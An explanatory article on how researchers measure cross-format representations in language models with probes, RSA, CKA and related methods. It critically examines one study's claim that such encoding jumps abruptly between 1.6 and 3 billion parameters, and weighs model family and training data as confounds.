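# Do cross-format representations in language models emerge gradually or abruptly with scale?

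## What is a cross-format representation, and how is it measured?

A cross-format representation is a pattern in a language model's internal activations that carries the same content whatever the format of the input. Format means the surface form of the content, such as a language, a script, program code, mathematical notation or the layout of a question. For example, modus ponens is the rule that lets one conclude Q from P and "if P then Q". An English version might be "If it rains, the ground gets wet. It is raining, so the ground is wet." In logical notation the rule is P → Q, P ⊢ Q. In Python it can be written as `def modus_ponens(p, q): return q if p else None`. Yuan and Su (2026), in *Beyond Language*, built a test set from 18 reasoning concepts of this kind, each written in these three formats and in Chinese, French and a terse step-by-step layout.

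The three texts share very little wording, yet a reader who knows all three notations sees the same inference in them. A language model may or may not represent that shared inference internally. Its internal states for the three texts could be unrelated. They could be close together, as *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) proposes for inputs with similar meaning in different languages and modalities. Or they could be far apart, because they mainly reflect format, and still have some smaller component in common. Whoever builds the test also partly decides what counts as the same content. The Python function, for example, defines a procedure without asserting anything or mentioning rain or ground.

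### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. To do this, it turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to each vector, partly by drawing on the vectors of earlier tokens. The vector for a given token after a given layer is called a hidden state. Its length is the model's width, and the number of layers is the model's depth. The parameter count is the number of values set by training, so "8B" in a model's name means it has about 8 billion parameters. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, so a ten-token sentence produces 320 hidden states of 4,096 numbers each.

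Parameter count does not determine a model's shape. OpenAI's GPT-2 XL has 1.6 billion parameters in 48 layers, while Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B has more than four times as many parameters in 28 layers. They also belong to different model families. A family is a series of models from one developer that share an architecture and, roughly, a training recipe. Anything that changes along with parameter count and could itself cause an observed difference is a confound.

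Researchers usually keep only the hidden state at the last token, because each token's hidden state can draw only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last can draw on the whole input. This makes comparison across formats harder, because different formats can end in different tokens. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) examines factual and arithmetic statements whose last token is always a full stop. The English version of modus ponens also ends in a full stop, but the Python version ends in `None` and the logical one in Q, so their last hidden states come from different tokens regardless of content.

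### The cross-format probe

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read some property from hidden states, while the model itself stays as it is. For a yes-or-no property, Poulis and colleagues use the standard linear form

$$p(\text{yes} \mid h) = \sigma\big(w \cdot (h - \mu)\big)$$

where $h$ is the hidden state, $\mu$ the mean over the training examples, $w$ a vector of weights that the probe learns, and $\sigma$ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The vector $w$ is a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe checks how far along it a hidden state lies. With more than two classes there is one such direction per class and the highest score wins. Researchers keep probes simple so that the work of computing the property stays with the model. Even a linear probe can memorise, though, and *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning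 from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the usual check, control tasks that give words random labels.

A probe's high accuracy alone shows little if content and format vary together. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Qwen3-14B to distinguish deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning, using a different benchmark for each. The probes reached 100% accuracy, but this fell to chance once the researchers removed the effects of the source benchmark, the number of answer options and the response length.

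A cross-format probe guards against this by training and testing on different formats. The experimenter takes K concepts, writes several instances of each in F formats, runs the model on all of them and saves the hidden states at some layer. The probe then trains on hidden states from format $s$ alone, with the concept as the label. With its weights frozen, it classifies the hidden states from format $t$, and the share it gets right is $a_{s \to t}$. The experimenter repeats this for every ordered pair of formats and averages:

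$$\bar{A} = \frac{1}{F(F-1)} \sum_{s \neq t} a_{s \to t}$$

This average is the cross-format probing accuracy. Guessing among K equally common classes gives an expected accuracy of 1/K, or 5.6% for Yuan and Su's 18 concepts. Each layer has its own accuracy, and studies commonly report the highest.

The order within a pair matters because transfer need not be symmetric. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, trained probes to read the value of a number from hidden states of Llama 3.2 1B. Probes trained on numbers in ordinary sentences also worked on synthetic arithmetic, but probes trained on synthetic arithmetic failed on ordinary sentences. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) reports a milder asymmetry, in which probes trained on English to recognise grammatical sentences transferred to other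 languages better than probes trained on other languages did. Yuan and Su's six formats make 30 ordered pairs, but they describe their average as covering 15 pairs, the number of unordered pairs, so it is unclear whether they included both directions.

Cross-format accuracy needs to be compared with within-format accuracy, $a_{t \to t}$, which is the accuracy of a probe trained and tested on separate examples of the same format. A low cross-format score can mean either that the content is hard to read in the target format or that the probe transfers poorly, and the comparison helps distinguish the two. Suppose a probe trained on English gets 50% on Python. If a probe trained on Python gets only 55%, the English probe recovers nearly everything readable in Python, and the main problem is that the content is hard to read there. If the Python probe gets 95%, the English probe misses about half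 of the readable content. Within-format accuracy is a practical ceiling, but a cross-format probe can exceed it, since a probe can learn a cleaner direction from an easy format than from a hard one.

Both figures also depend on the label budget, the number of labelled examples used to train the probe. Yuan and Su use 54 per format, three for each concept, and their hidden states have 1,600 to 4,096 dimensions. A linear classifier can fit almost any labelling of so few points in so many dimensions, so they use a ridge classifier, which penalises large weights.

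### A toy example in two dimensions

Suppose hidden states have only two coordinates, the first encoding content ("yes" or "no") and the second encoding format (A or B). In format A, "yes" sits at (1, 1) and "no" at (−1, 1). In format B, "yes" sits at (1, −1) and "no" at (−1, −1). A probe trained on A learns to classify points by the sign of the first coordinate. It also classifies both B points correctly, so transfer is perfect even though the formats are far apart.

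If format B is now shifted to the right, so that "yes" is at (4, −1) and "no" is at (2, −1), the probe labels both "yes" and scores 50%, which is chance. The same direction still separates "yes" from "no", and only the threshold is wrong. Subtracting each format's own mean corrects it.

Transfer also fails if content in format B runs along the vertical axis, with "yes" at (0, −1) and "no" at (0, −3). The probe trained on A uses only the first coordinate, which is zero in both cases, so it does no better than chance. But a probe trained on both formats at once can find a line that separates "yes" from "no" for all four points (for instance, "yes" wherever 4x + y + 2 is positive). A jointly trained probe's success is therefore weaker evidence for a shared code than transfer from one format to the other.

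The last arrangement swaps the content labels in B, so that "yes" is at (−1, −1) and "no" is at (1, −1). The probe from A gets every B item wrong. Training a probe on both formats doesn't help either, because no straight line separates the two "yes" points from the two "no" points.

Something close to this reversal occurs in real models. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, studied hidden states for true and false statements, some affirmative ("The city of Paris is in France") and some negated. Negation changes what a sentence claims, so it is not a change of format in the sense used here, but the geometry carries over. They approximate each hidden state as

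$$\hat{a} = \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

with $\tau$ = +1 for true and −1 for false, and $p$ = +1 for affirmative and −1 for negated statements. The direction $t_G$ separates true from false in both kinds of sentence, and $t_P$ flips its sign with negation. A probe trained on affirmative statements cannot tell the two directions apart and learns roughly their sum. If they are at right angles, its score for a negated statement is proportional to $\tau(\lVert t_G \rVert^2 - \lVert t_P \rVert^2)$. So the probe transfers where $t_G$ is the larger, fails where the two are equal, and gives reversed answers where $t_P$ is the larger.

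Poulis and colleagues found that the representation of truth changes across the layers of the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. In layers 4 to 10, probes trained on affirmative statements classified affirmative statements almost perfectly but got nearly all negated ones wrong. At layer 7, the direction that flips sign under negation accounted for about 0.38 of the truth-related variance, and the general truth direction accounted for about 0.1. The two were about equal by layer 12. In the middle layers the general direction accounted for more, and the probes also worked on negated statements. Someone who looked at only one early layer would have concluded that the model has no shared representation of truth.

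### Measures other than probes

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience. The researcher computes the distance between the hidden states for each pair of items, then correlates this table of distances with a predicted one, for example 0 for pairs with the same content and 1 for all other pairs. A second predicted table can assign 0 to pairs with the same format. Comparing the two correlations shows whether content or format better explains the distances between hidden states. A probe may not show this, because it can detect content that accounts for very little of the variation in the hidden states. Because RSA compares tables of distances, it can compare two systems without matching their individual units. *Representational geometry*, a review of the method in brain research, describes this as RSA's main convenience.

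Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares two sets of hidden states directly. Let $X$ hold the hidden states for $n$ items in format A, one row per item, and $Y$ those for the same items in format B, both with their column means subtracted. The linear version that Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for neural networks is

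$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^{\top}Y \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1, needs no labels, and ignores rotation, reflection and uniform scaling. It can therefore detect that two formats arrange their items in the same shape even where a probe fails because the shape points another way. All four toy arrangements score 1, including the ones where the probe is at chance or always wrong.

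RSA and CKA both need a null baseline, which is the score when the relation being measured is absent. Researchers obtain it by repeatedly shuffling the labels or the pairing of items and recomputing the score. The baseline for CKA is not zero, and *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that it rises with width when the number of items stays fixed.

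Sparse autoencoders are separate networks trained to rebuild each hidden state from a few active features out of a large dictionary. *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026) measures overlap by dividing the number of features that both versions of a sentence activate by the number that either activates. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) applies the same ratio to 300 sentences in Google's Gemma-3-27B and finds a mean overlap of 0.73 between Serbian in Latin and in Cyrillic letters. Unlike a probe, which tests one property chosen beforehand, feature overlap covers whatever the dictionary captures and identifies which features two formats share.

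In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on an item in format B, replaces the hidden state at one layer with the one the same content produced in format A, and compares the output with that of a normal run. This tests how the later layers use the hidden state, whereas probes, RSA, CKA and feature overlap only describe hidden states.

### Readable, shared, used

Three claims are easy to confuse. The weakest is that, for each format, some probe can recover the content. A stronger claim is that the formats share a code, so a single probe can recover the content in all of them. The strongest is that the model uses this shared code to produce its output.

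In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) trained probes to predict the logarithm of numbers written in decimal form (580) and in scientific notation (5.7 × 10²). In Mistral-7B, a probe trained on both notations explained over 99.8% of the variance, so a single probe can read a number's size from either notation. But a probe trained only on decimals explained 56% of the variance on scientific notation, and one trained only on scientific notation explained 34% on decimals. The two notations share a direction that a probe can find when trained on both, but a probe trained on one learns a direction partly specific to that notation.

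Detecting a representation in a model does not show that the model uses it. Yuchi and colleagues studied seven open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and found that a linear classifier on the hidden states identified the larger of two numbers in different notations with over 90% accuracy. When asked directly, the same models answered correctly 50 to 70% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The researchers did not trace how the models use these representations during a run.

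Showing that a model uses a representation requires intervening on it. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) does this in small models that process nested brackets, a task where the correct procedure is known. Probes could read three quantities from the hidden states: the nesting depth, the distance between brackets in the nested structure, and which open bracket is due to close next. Erasing the directions for depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, but blocking the path that carries information about which bracket closes next destroyed it.

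### What would count as a jump

Cross-format probing accuracy changes gradually with scale if it follows a smooth curve as parameter count grows, and abruptly if most of the change falls between two neighbouring model sizes. An experiment on a handful of models cannot establish a true discontinuity, because a smooth curve with sharp enough bends can pass through any finite set of points. Researchers can, however, test whether the change between two neighbouring sizes is larger than the trend and measurement error can explain.

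Model sizes spread over orders of magnitude, so it makes sense to count in doublings. Let $A(N)$ be the accuracy at $N$ parameters and $r$ the gain per doubling that the other neighbouring sizes show. The excess of the step from $N_1$ to $N_2$ is

$$J = A(N_2) - A(N_1) - r \log_2(N_2/N_1)$$

and the step is a jump if $J$ exceeds the error on the step. Imagine four models of 1, 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters with accuracies of 30, 35, 50 and 55%. The outer steps suggest 5 points per doubling, the middle step is 15, and the excess is 10. With an error of 4 points that is a jump; with an error of 12 it is not. The error has to cover the limited number of test items and also the luck of the training run, since two models of the same size and recipe can differ. If the trend itself bends, $r$ has to bend with it, which takes more sizes to estimate. Two sizes alone give a difference and no trend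 at all. Yuan and Su's proposal of a qualitative shift between 1.6 and 3 billion parameters is a claim about one such step.

A jump in this sense is an abrupt change between finished models of different sizes. Change during a single model's training is a separate question, which researchers study with checkpoints, copies of the model saved at intervals. A shared code could appear suddenly in every training run while the finished models improve smoothly with size, and the reverse is also possible. When a representation appears in training also depends on the measure. In Pythia-6.9B, from a family of open models with published checkpoints, *Learning to Read Out* (2026) finds that hidden states encode whether a subject is singular or plural before the model's output step expresses it. The timing is largely unknown for codes shared between languages. *Linear representations of grammaticality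 in neural language models* (2026) found probes that work across languages in all five models it tested, though fewer than within one language, and it leaves open when in training such a code emerges.

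## What did the study that reported a jump find?

The claim of a jump rests on one sentence in a paper that Yuan and Su posted in May 2026, which is mostly about whether models have a shared representation of reasoning at all. They compared five models. Cross-format probing accuracy was 32.7% for the smallest, which has 1.6 billion parameters, and 52.8% for the next smallest, which has 3 billion. The accuracies of the four larger models were all within 7.5 points of each other.

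### The benchmark, the models and the probe

Their benchmark, TriForm, has 18 reasoning concepts from arithmetic, logic, relations, causation and space, such as finding a greatest common divisor and De Morgan's laws. Each concept has three instances with different numbers, entities or configurations. A program writes every instance in all six formats, which makes 324 texts (18 × 3 × 6), or 54 per format.

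The study tested GPT-2 XL, Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. All are base models, which have not had the further training that turns a model into an assistant. Only the two Qwen models belong to the same family. Yuan and Su count three families because they group Llama with Mistral, but different companies trained those two. The step from 1.6 to 3 billion parameters is therefore also a change from GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model that OpenAI trained on mostly English web pages, to Qwen2.5-3B, a 2024 model from Alibaba.

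For each model, layer and pair of formats, they take the last-token hidden states of the 54 texts in one format and fit a ridge classifier, which solves

$$\min_W \; \lVert Y - HW \rVert_F^2 + \alpha \lVert W \rVert_F^2$$

Each row of $H$ is one hidden state, each column of $Y$ marks which texts express one concept, $W$ holds the weights, and $\alpha$ = 0.1 sets the penalty on large weights. The penalty's effect depends on the scale of the hidden states. Halving every hidden state, for example, has the same effect as quadrupling $\alpha$. Models differ in that scale and Yuan and Su mention no rescaling, so the same $\alpha$ may have a strong effect in one model and a negligible effect in another.

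Three training examples per concept is very few. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) compared symbolic arithmetic, word problems and Python code in three Llama models, and trained each probe on 80% of roughly 9,000 to 10,000 prompts. Each probe predicted a numerical answer within a single format, so the accuracies are not comparable with TriForm's. The prompts avoid TriForm's problem of formats that end in different kinds of token. Every prompt ends just before a single-token answer, so the last position plays the same role in all three formats.

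### The accuracies and the claim

The table gives the main results. Chance for the probe is 5.6%. The CKA columns compare, in order, three languages with one another (English, Chinese and French); three symbol systems with one another (prose, code and mathematical notation); and the step-by-step layout with those three symbol systems.

| Model | Probing accuracy | Concept RSA | Format RSA | CKA, languages | CKA, symbol systems | CKA, layout |
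|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL (1.6B) | 32.7% | 0.100 | 0.430 | 0.751 | 0.756 | 0.726 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.8% | 0.126 | 0.501 | 0.812 | 0.775 | 0.768 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 0.150 | 0.485 | 0.844 | 0.817 | 0.792 |
| Mistral-7B | 60.3% | 0.200 | 0.529 | 0.867 | 0.833 | 0.823 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.9% | 0.165 | 0.525 | 0.835 | 0.819 | 0.817 |

Yuan and Su write that the first step "suggests a qualitative shift in format-agnostic encoding between 1.6B and 3B parameters", but they do not test this further. They attribute Mistral-7B's 6.4-point lead over the larger Llama-3.1-8B to the diversity of the training data, and they read Mistral's high concept RSA as a sign that the composition of the data matters beyond parameter count. They do not apply the same explanation to GPT-2 XL and Qwen2.5-3B, where it fits at least as well.

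The first step, from 1.6 to 3 billion parameters, shows a larger gain than the trend within a model family predicts. The only such trend comes from the two Qwen models. From 3 to 7 billion parameters, which is 1.22 doublings, Qwen gains 7.0 points, or 5.7 per doubling. At that rate, the 0.91 doublings in the first step should add 5.2 points. The observed gain is 20.1 points, which leaves an excess $J$ of 14.9. This excess is large, but two models are too few to establish a trend reliably, and a smooth curve that flattens as it rises would be steeper at the lower end anyway.

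Yuan and Su give only the average accuracy across the 15 pairs of formats, five of which involve Chinese. If GPT-2 XL were at chance on those five, its average on the other ten would be about 46%, and much of the 20-point gap would come from a single language. The published figures neither support this possibility nor rule it out, but accuracies for each pair would help test it.

### Do the other measures jump at the same place?

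The concept RSA values look tiny, but they could not reach 1 even in a model that sorted the texts perfectly by concept. The predicted table has only two values, 0 and 1, while the measured distances are nearly all different. Yuan and Su use Spearman's correlation, which compares ranks. If a share $q$ of the pairs has the value 0, the highest possible correlation is

$$\rho_{\max} = \sqrt{3q(1-q)}$$

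In TriForm, 2,754 of the 52,326 pairs of texts share a concept, so concept RSA can be at most about 0.39. GPT-2 XL reaches 26% of that maximum, Qwen2.5-3B 33%, Qwen2.5-7B 39% and Mistral-7B 52%. The maximum for format RSA is about 0.64, because 8,586 pairs share a format.

Concept RSA rises by 0.026 from GPT-2 XL to Qwen2.5-3B and by 0.024 from there to Qwen2.5-7B. Per doubling of parameter count, the gains are 0.029 and 0.020. This slight slowing is nothing like the break in the probing accuracies. The largest gap between adjacent models in the table is between Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, which have the same nominal size. All the values are significant at p < 0.001 in a permutation test, but that test shows only whether each model has any concept signal, not whether two models differ.

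Format RSA does jump at the first step, rising by 0.071 from GPT-2 XL to Qwen2.5-3B, and then falls by 0.016 between the two Qwen models. Format therefore accounts for more of the distances between hidden states in Qwen2.5-3B than in GPT-2 XL, even though the probe transfers much better in Qwen2.5-3B. The two results are compatible, since a probe can transfer perfectly between formats whose hidden states lie far apart, but they make it hard to describe the first step as a general shift away from format-specific representations.

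CKA rises more at the first step than at the second between languages (0.061, then 0.032) and for layout (0.042, then 0.024), but less between symbol systems (0.019, then 0.042). If something changes sharply between these two models, the CKA gains suggest that it is mainly in English, Chinese and French, and much less in code and notation. GPT-2's mostly English training is the most obvious possible explanation for the gain between languages. Yuan and Su report no shuffled baseline for CKA, so part of each gain may come from the greater width of the larger models. The spread between the highest and lowest of the three kinds of CKA does not narrow steadily with scale, although Yuan and Su describe them as converging. It is narrowest in Llama-3.1-8B, at 0.018, but next narrowest in GPT-2 XL, at 0.030, and it widens to 0.052 in Qwen2.5-7B.

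They also measured how evenly each coordinate of the hidden state responds to the six formats. For each coordinate, they averaged the absolute activation in each format, turned the six averages into shares, and computed the entropy of those shares, which is highest when the coordinate responds equally to all formats. They then set a threshold at the 90th percentile of these entropies. The proportion of coordinates above it peaks in the middle layers, at 20.0% in GPT-2 XL, 23.3% in Qwen2.5-3B and 19.5% in Qwen2.5-7B. These peaks show no trend with model size, but they could hardly show one, because a percentile threshold locates the coordinates that respond most evenly without counting how many a model has.

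### The ten-dimensional concept subspace

The paper centres on a small set of directions that Yuan and Su call the Format-Agnostic Reasoning Subspace. To find it at a given layer, they average each concept's 18 hidden states, three from each of six formats. Every concept appears equally often in every format, so averaging cancels much of what is specific to format. Principal component analysis then finds the directions along which the 18 concept averages, or centroids, differ most. The centroids can differ along at most 17 directions, and Yuan and Su keep the first ten, which capture 85 to 87% of the variance between centroids. They then repeat the cross-format probing using only the coordinates along those ten directions.

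| Model | All dimensions | Ten-dimensional subspace | 3 concepts held out | 6 held out | 9 held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 32.7% | 52.8% | 38.2 ± 4.1% | 33.7 ± 5.2% | 29.1 ± 6.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.8% | 64.4% | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 68.0% | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| Mistral-7B | 60.3% | 70.5% | 45.1 ± 3.8% | 40.3 ± 4.5% | 35.6 ± 5.7% |
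| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.9% | 71.9% | 43.8 ± 3.5% | 38.9 ± 4.8% | 33.2 ± 5.4% |

GPT-2 XL gains the most from the subspace. It reaches 52.8%, which happens to be Qwen2.5-3B's score without the subspace. When both models use it, the gap between them shrinks from 20.1 to 11.6 points, and the part of the gap that exceeds the Qwen trend falls from 14.9 to 8.9 points. Llama-3.1-8B gains almost as much as GPT-2 XL and overtakes Mistral-7B, so the comparison no longer supports Yuan and Su's argument for data diversity. It's plausible that GPT-2 XL holds more shared content than its first score suggests, and that a probe with 54 examples fails to find it among 1,600 dimensions.

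That reading needs care because the subspace accuracies are not held out. The code in the paper's appendix computes each concept's centroid by averaging all texts with that label, in all six formats. The centroids therefore include the texts on which the probe is later tested, with their correct labels. This can produce apparent transfer where there is none. Suppose the hidden states were pure noise, with 1,600 independent coordinates of mean 0 and variance 1, and the 18 labels were assigned at random. Each text would make up one eighteenth of its own centroid, so its dot product with that centroid would average 1,600/18, or about 89. Its dot product with any other centroid would average zero, with a standard deviation of about 9. The texts would therefore separate almost perfectly by label, even though the labels were random.

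Real hidden states vary mostly along far fewer than 1,600 directions, so the effect must be smaller there, but its size is unknown. Shuffling the concept labels, refitting the subspace and probing again would measure it, but Yuan and Su report no such control for these accuracies. Concept RSA inside the subspace has the same problem. It is also nearly saturated, at 0.317 in GPT-2 XL and 0.357 to 0.368 in the others, against a maximum of 0.39, so larger models can't score much higher than smaller ones.

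The held-out columns are the better evidence. For these, Yuan and Su fit the subspace on some concepts and test it on the rest, with ten random splits for each number of held-out concepts. GPT-2 XL trails Mistral-7B by 6.5 to 6.9 points and Llama-3.1-8B by 4.1 to 5.6, compared with 27.6 and 21.2 points when all dimensions are used and no concepts are held out. The remaining gaps are about as large as the ± figures, which presumably give the spread over the splits. However, these columns omit the two Qwen models, so we can't use them to measure the step at issue.

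These accuracies are also hard to interpret. Yuan and Su give chance as 5.6%, which is right if the probe chooses among all 18 concepts. If it chooses only among the held-out ones, chance is 33% when there are three, and GPT-2 XL's 38.2% is barely better than guessing. They also report a range of 29 to 43% for nine held-out concepts in the main text, but the highest figure in the appendix is 35.6%. A Qwen model may have reached 43%. If so, it would be 14 points above GPT-2 XL, and the held-out results would be much stronger evidence for a jump.

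### How large is the error?

Yuan and Su give no interval for any full-space probing accuracy. For a single pair of formats, the standard error of an accuracy $p$ on $n$ independent test items is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 50% accuracy on 54 items, the standard error is 6.8 points. But the three instances of each concept resemble each other, so a probe that classifies one correctly will tend to classify the others correctly too. If only the 18 concepts count as independent, the standard error rises to 11.8 points.

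Averaging over pairs of formats brings the error down, though by less than one might hope. The same 54 texts serve as the test set whenever their format is the target, and the same 18 concepts run through every pair. If the errors of any two pairs have correlation $c$, the standard error of an average over $m$ pairs is

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{avg}} = \mathrm{SE}\,\sqrt{\frac{1+(m-1)c}{m}}$$

With 15 pairs and the cautious figure of 11.8 points, this gives 3.0 points if the pairs are uncorrelated, 6.9 if $c$ = 0.3 and 8.6 if $c$ = 0.5. We can't tell from the published numbers which is closest.

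If two models' errors are independent, the standard error of the difference between them is 1.4 times that of a single model's average. At $c$ = 0.3 that is about 10 points, so the 20.1-point gap between GPT-2 XL and Qwen2.5-3B is about two standard errors. The excess over the trend is less certain because it depends on three models, which makes its standard error 2.1 times that of a single average. At $c$ = 0.3 that is about 15 points, as large as the excess itself. If the pairs are uncorrelated, it is 6.5 points, and the excess is a little over two standard errors.

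These figures probably overstate the error. All five models are tested on the same 18 concepts, and a concept that is hard for one is likely to be hard for the others. That shared difficulty cancels out when one model's score is subtracted from another's. The right calculation would resample the concepts many times, recompute every model's average each time and look at the spread of the differences. Yuan and Su use this kind of resampling for their patching results, but all five of their main estimates lie above the upper end of their own 95% intervals, so something in that table or calculation is wrong. Resampling the probing accuracies would probably confirm that Qwen2.5-3B beats GPT-2 XL on this benchmark. It is much less certain that it would also confirm a break in the trend, and resampling test items cannot show how much two training runs of the same recipe would differ.

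### What else could the probe be picking up?

The probe trains on all 54 texts in one format and is tested on all 54 in another. Yuan and Su describe no split by instance, so every test text is a translation of a training text. The English and French versions of modus ponens, for example, are both about rain and wet ground, and a probe could match them on the weather without detecting the inference. One of the listed arithmetic examples is the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18. If the Python and notation versions use the same numbers, as an exact translation would require, the probe could identify the concept from the numbers alone. Training on two instances of each concept and testing on the third would prevent this kind of matching.

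Some texts name their concept. The Python version of modus ponens defines a function called `modus_ponens`, and the step-by-step version contains "Rule: MP". The last hidden state can draw on those earlier tokens. A model that has read a lot of code and logic will get more from such a name than one that has not, so the names could widen the gap between two models even if both handle the inference the same way. Some items also mix formats. The paper's examples of English items include $A \cap B$, $f(g(x))$ and $\neg(A \land B) = (\neg A) \lor (\neg B)$, none of which is English prose. If these are the actual texts rather than shorthand for them, transfer from English to notation involves almost no change of format for those concepts.

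Yuan and Su state that the formats share almost no tokens, but they give no measurement. A simple check is to calculate the share of distinct words that two sets of text have in common. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) reports this share, at most 17.1%, for pairs of subject areas in its test of whether a probe for specious claims about methodology carries over between them. In TriForm's modus ponens example, the share is zero between English and French and about 6% between English and Python. It is 40% between mathematical notation and the step-by-step layout, because P and Q appear in both.

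Low word overlap would not rule out topic as the explanation, since a translation keeps its topic even when it shares no words with the original. A correction for TriForm like the one Sahoo and colleagues made would remove from the hidden states whatever can be predicted from the numbers, entities and rule names. Another remedy would be to write new texts that use rain and wet ground to illustrate several different rules.

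### Stated limitations and later work

The limitations that Yuan and Su list mostly concern how far their subspace generalises. They studied only base models, none above 8 billion parameters. Finding the subspace requires concept labels. They generated the stimuli with a program, and natural reasoning may mix formats in more complex ways. The layout comparison used a single format, and they did not trace which parts of the network produce the subspace. They do not list the three limitations that matter most for the claim about scale, which are the change of model family between the two smallest models, the use of only 54 training examples and the missing intervals.

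As of early October 2026, there seems to be no revised version of the paper, public code repository or published reply. The appendix includes the core functions and one concept written out in its formats, with a placeholder where the Chinese text should be. An outsider would have to rebuild the benchmark to check the numbers. By contrast, Naganna and colleagues released their code and data.

Only one later paper appears to cite the study. Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026), in *Logical subspace in LLMs*, mention it in one sentence, as a hint that variables for logical operations may occupy few dimensions. They search for the smallest subspace that preserves a model's verdicts on short logical arguments when they remove everything outside it. They find that two dimensions are enough at layer 22 of Qwen3-8B, and one is enough at layer 21 of Gemma-4-12B. But all their arguments are in English, some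 with invented words, and they test only one model size per family, so their results neither support nor weaken the claim of a jump.

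## Can model family and training data explain the jump?

Qwen2.5-3B has roughly twice as many parameters as GPT-2 XL. It was also trained on more than a thousand times as much distinct text, including languages that OpenAI had filtered out of GPT-2's corpus. Any of these differences could raise cross-format probing accuracy.

### The training data of GPT-2 XL and Qwen2.5-3B

Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, describe how OpenAI built GPT-2's training corpus, WebText. They collected the pages behind Reddit links that had earned at least three karma (roughly, net upvotes), then removed duplicates and Wikipedia pages. This left about 8 million documents, or 40 GB of text. They also removed non-English pages, but a language detector still found 10 MB of French in the corpus, or one part in 4,000. They give no figure for Chinese.

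Some French remained in GPT-2's training data after filtering, because English pages sometimes quote a French sentence and translate it. GPT-2 XL scored 11.5 when translating French into English on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations from 0 to 100. The best system trained without translated examples scored 33.5 at the time. So GPT-2 XL had learned some link between the two languages from very little French text.

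Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion tokens, up from 7 trillion for Qwen2, according to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024). The *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) describes the earlier model's corpus as multilingual. For Qwen2.5, Alibaba also included training data from two specialised models, Qwen2.5-Math and Qwen2.5-Coder. *A Comparative Study of Specialized LLMs as Dense Retrievers* (2025) gives the sizes of their corpora as over 1 trillion and over 5.5 trillion tokens, respectively. Alibaba does not state how much of either corpus went into the general models, but even 1% of the mathematics corpus would be about as much text as all of WebText.

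| | GPT-2 XL | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 2019 | 2024 |
| Parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
| Training text | 40 GB, roughly 10 billion tokens | 18 trillion tokens |
| Non-English text | pages filtered out, 10 MB of French left | multilingual, share not stated |
| Code | share not stated | Qwen2.5-Coder data added, share not stated |
| Mathematics | share not stated, Wikipedia removed | Qwen2.5-Math data added, share not stated |
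| Vocabulary | 50,257 tokens | 151,643 tokens |
| Context length | 1,024 tokens | 32,768 tokens |
| Layers | 48 | 36 |
| Width | 1,600 | not stated |

The figure of 10 billion tokens assumes four bytes per token, which is typical for English. Qwen2.5-3B has about twice as many parameters as GPT-2 XL (about one doubling) and, on that assumption, was trained on 1,800 times as much distinct text (about eleven doublings). OpenAI made more than one pass over WebText, but Radford and colleagues do not say how many. Ten passes would reduce the ratio of tokens processed to 180, or seven and a half doublings.

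The difference in context length should not matter, because TriForm's texts are short. Both tokenizers can encode any text, because they fall back on single bytes. But OpenAI built GPT-2's vocabulary for a corpus that was nearly all English, and a Chinese character takes three bytes, so GPT-2 often has to combine several tokens to form one character.

The share of code in WebText is unknown because OpenAI never released the corpus, and this is the most awkward gap in the evidence. OpenWebText2's *WebText Background* describes an open reproduction of about the same size, with 8,013,769 documents, in which anyone could count the code and logical notation. That count would only estimate the amount in WebText, since OpenAI did not disclose all of its cleaning steps.

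### How much of the gap does size account for?

If the Qwen rate of 5.7 points per doubling also holds below 3 billion parameters, a Qwen model of $N$ billion parameters should score

$$\hat{A}(N) = 52.8 + 5.7\,\log_2(N/3)$$

At 1.6 billion this gives 47.6%, so size accounts for 5.2 points of the gap. The excess of 14.9 points found earlier is left for everything else that differs between the models. (Radford and colleagues give GPT-2 XL 1,542 million parameters, slightly fewer than the 1.6 billion in Yuan and Su. Using their number lowers the excess by about 0.3 points.)

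Training data could explain the remaining 14.9 points without having a large effect. Spread over eleven doublings of distinct text, the gain would be 1.4 points per doubling, a quarter of the gain per doubling of parameters in the Qwen models. This is only a plausibility check, because nobody has measured the actual gain per doubling of text on TriForm, and the mix of languages changed along with the amount of text.

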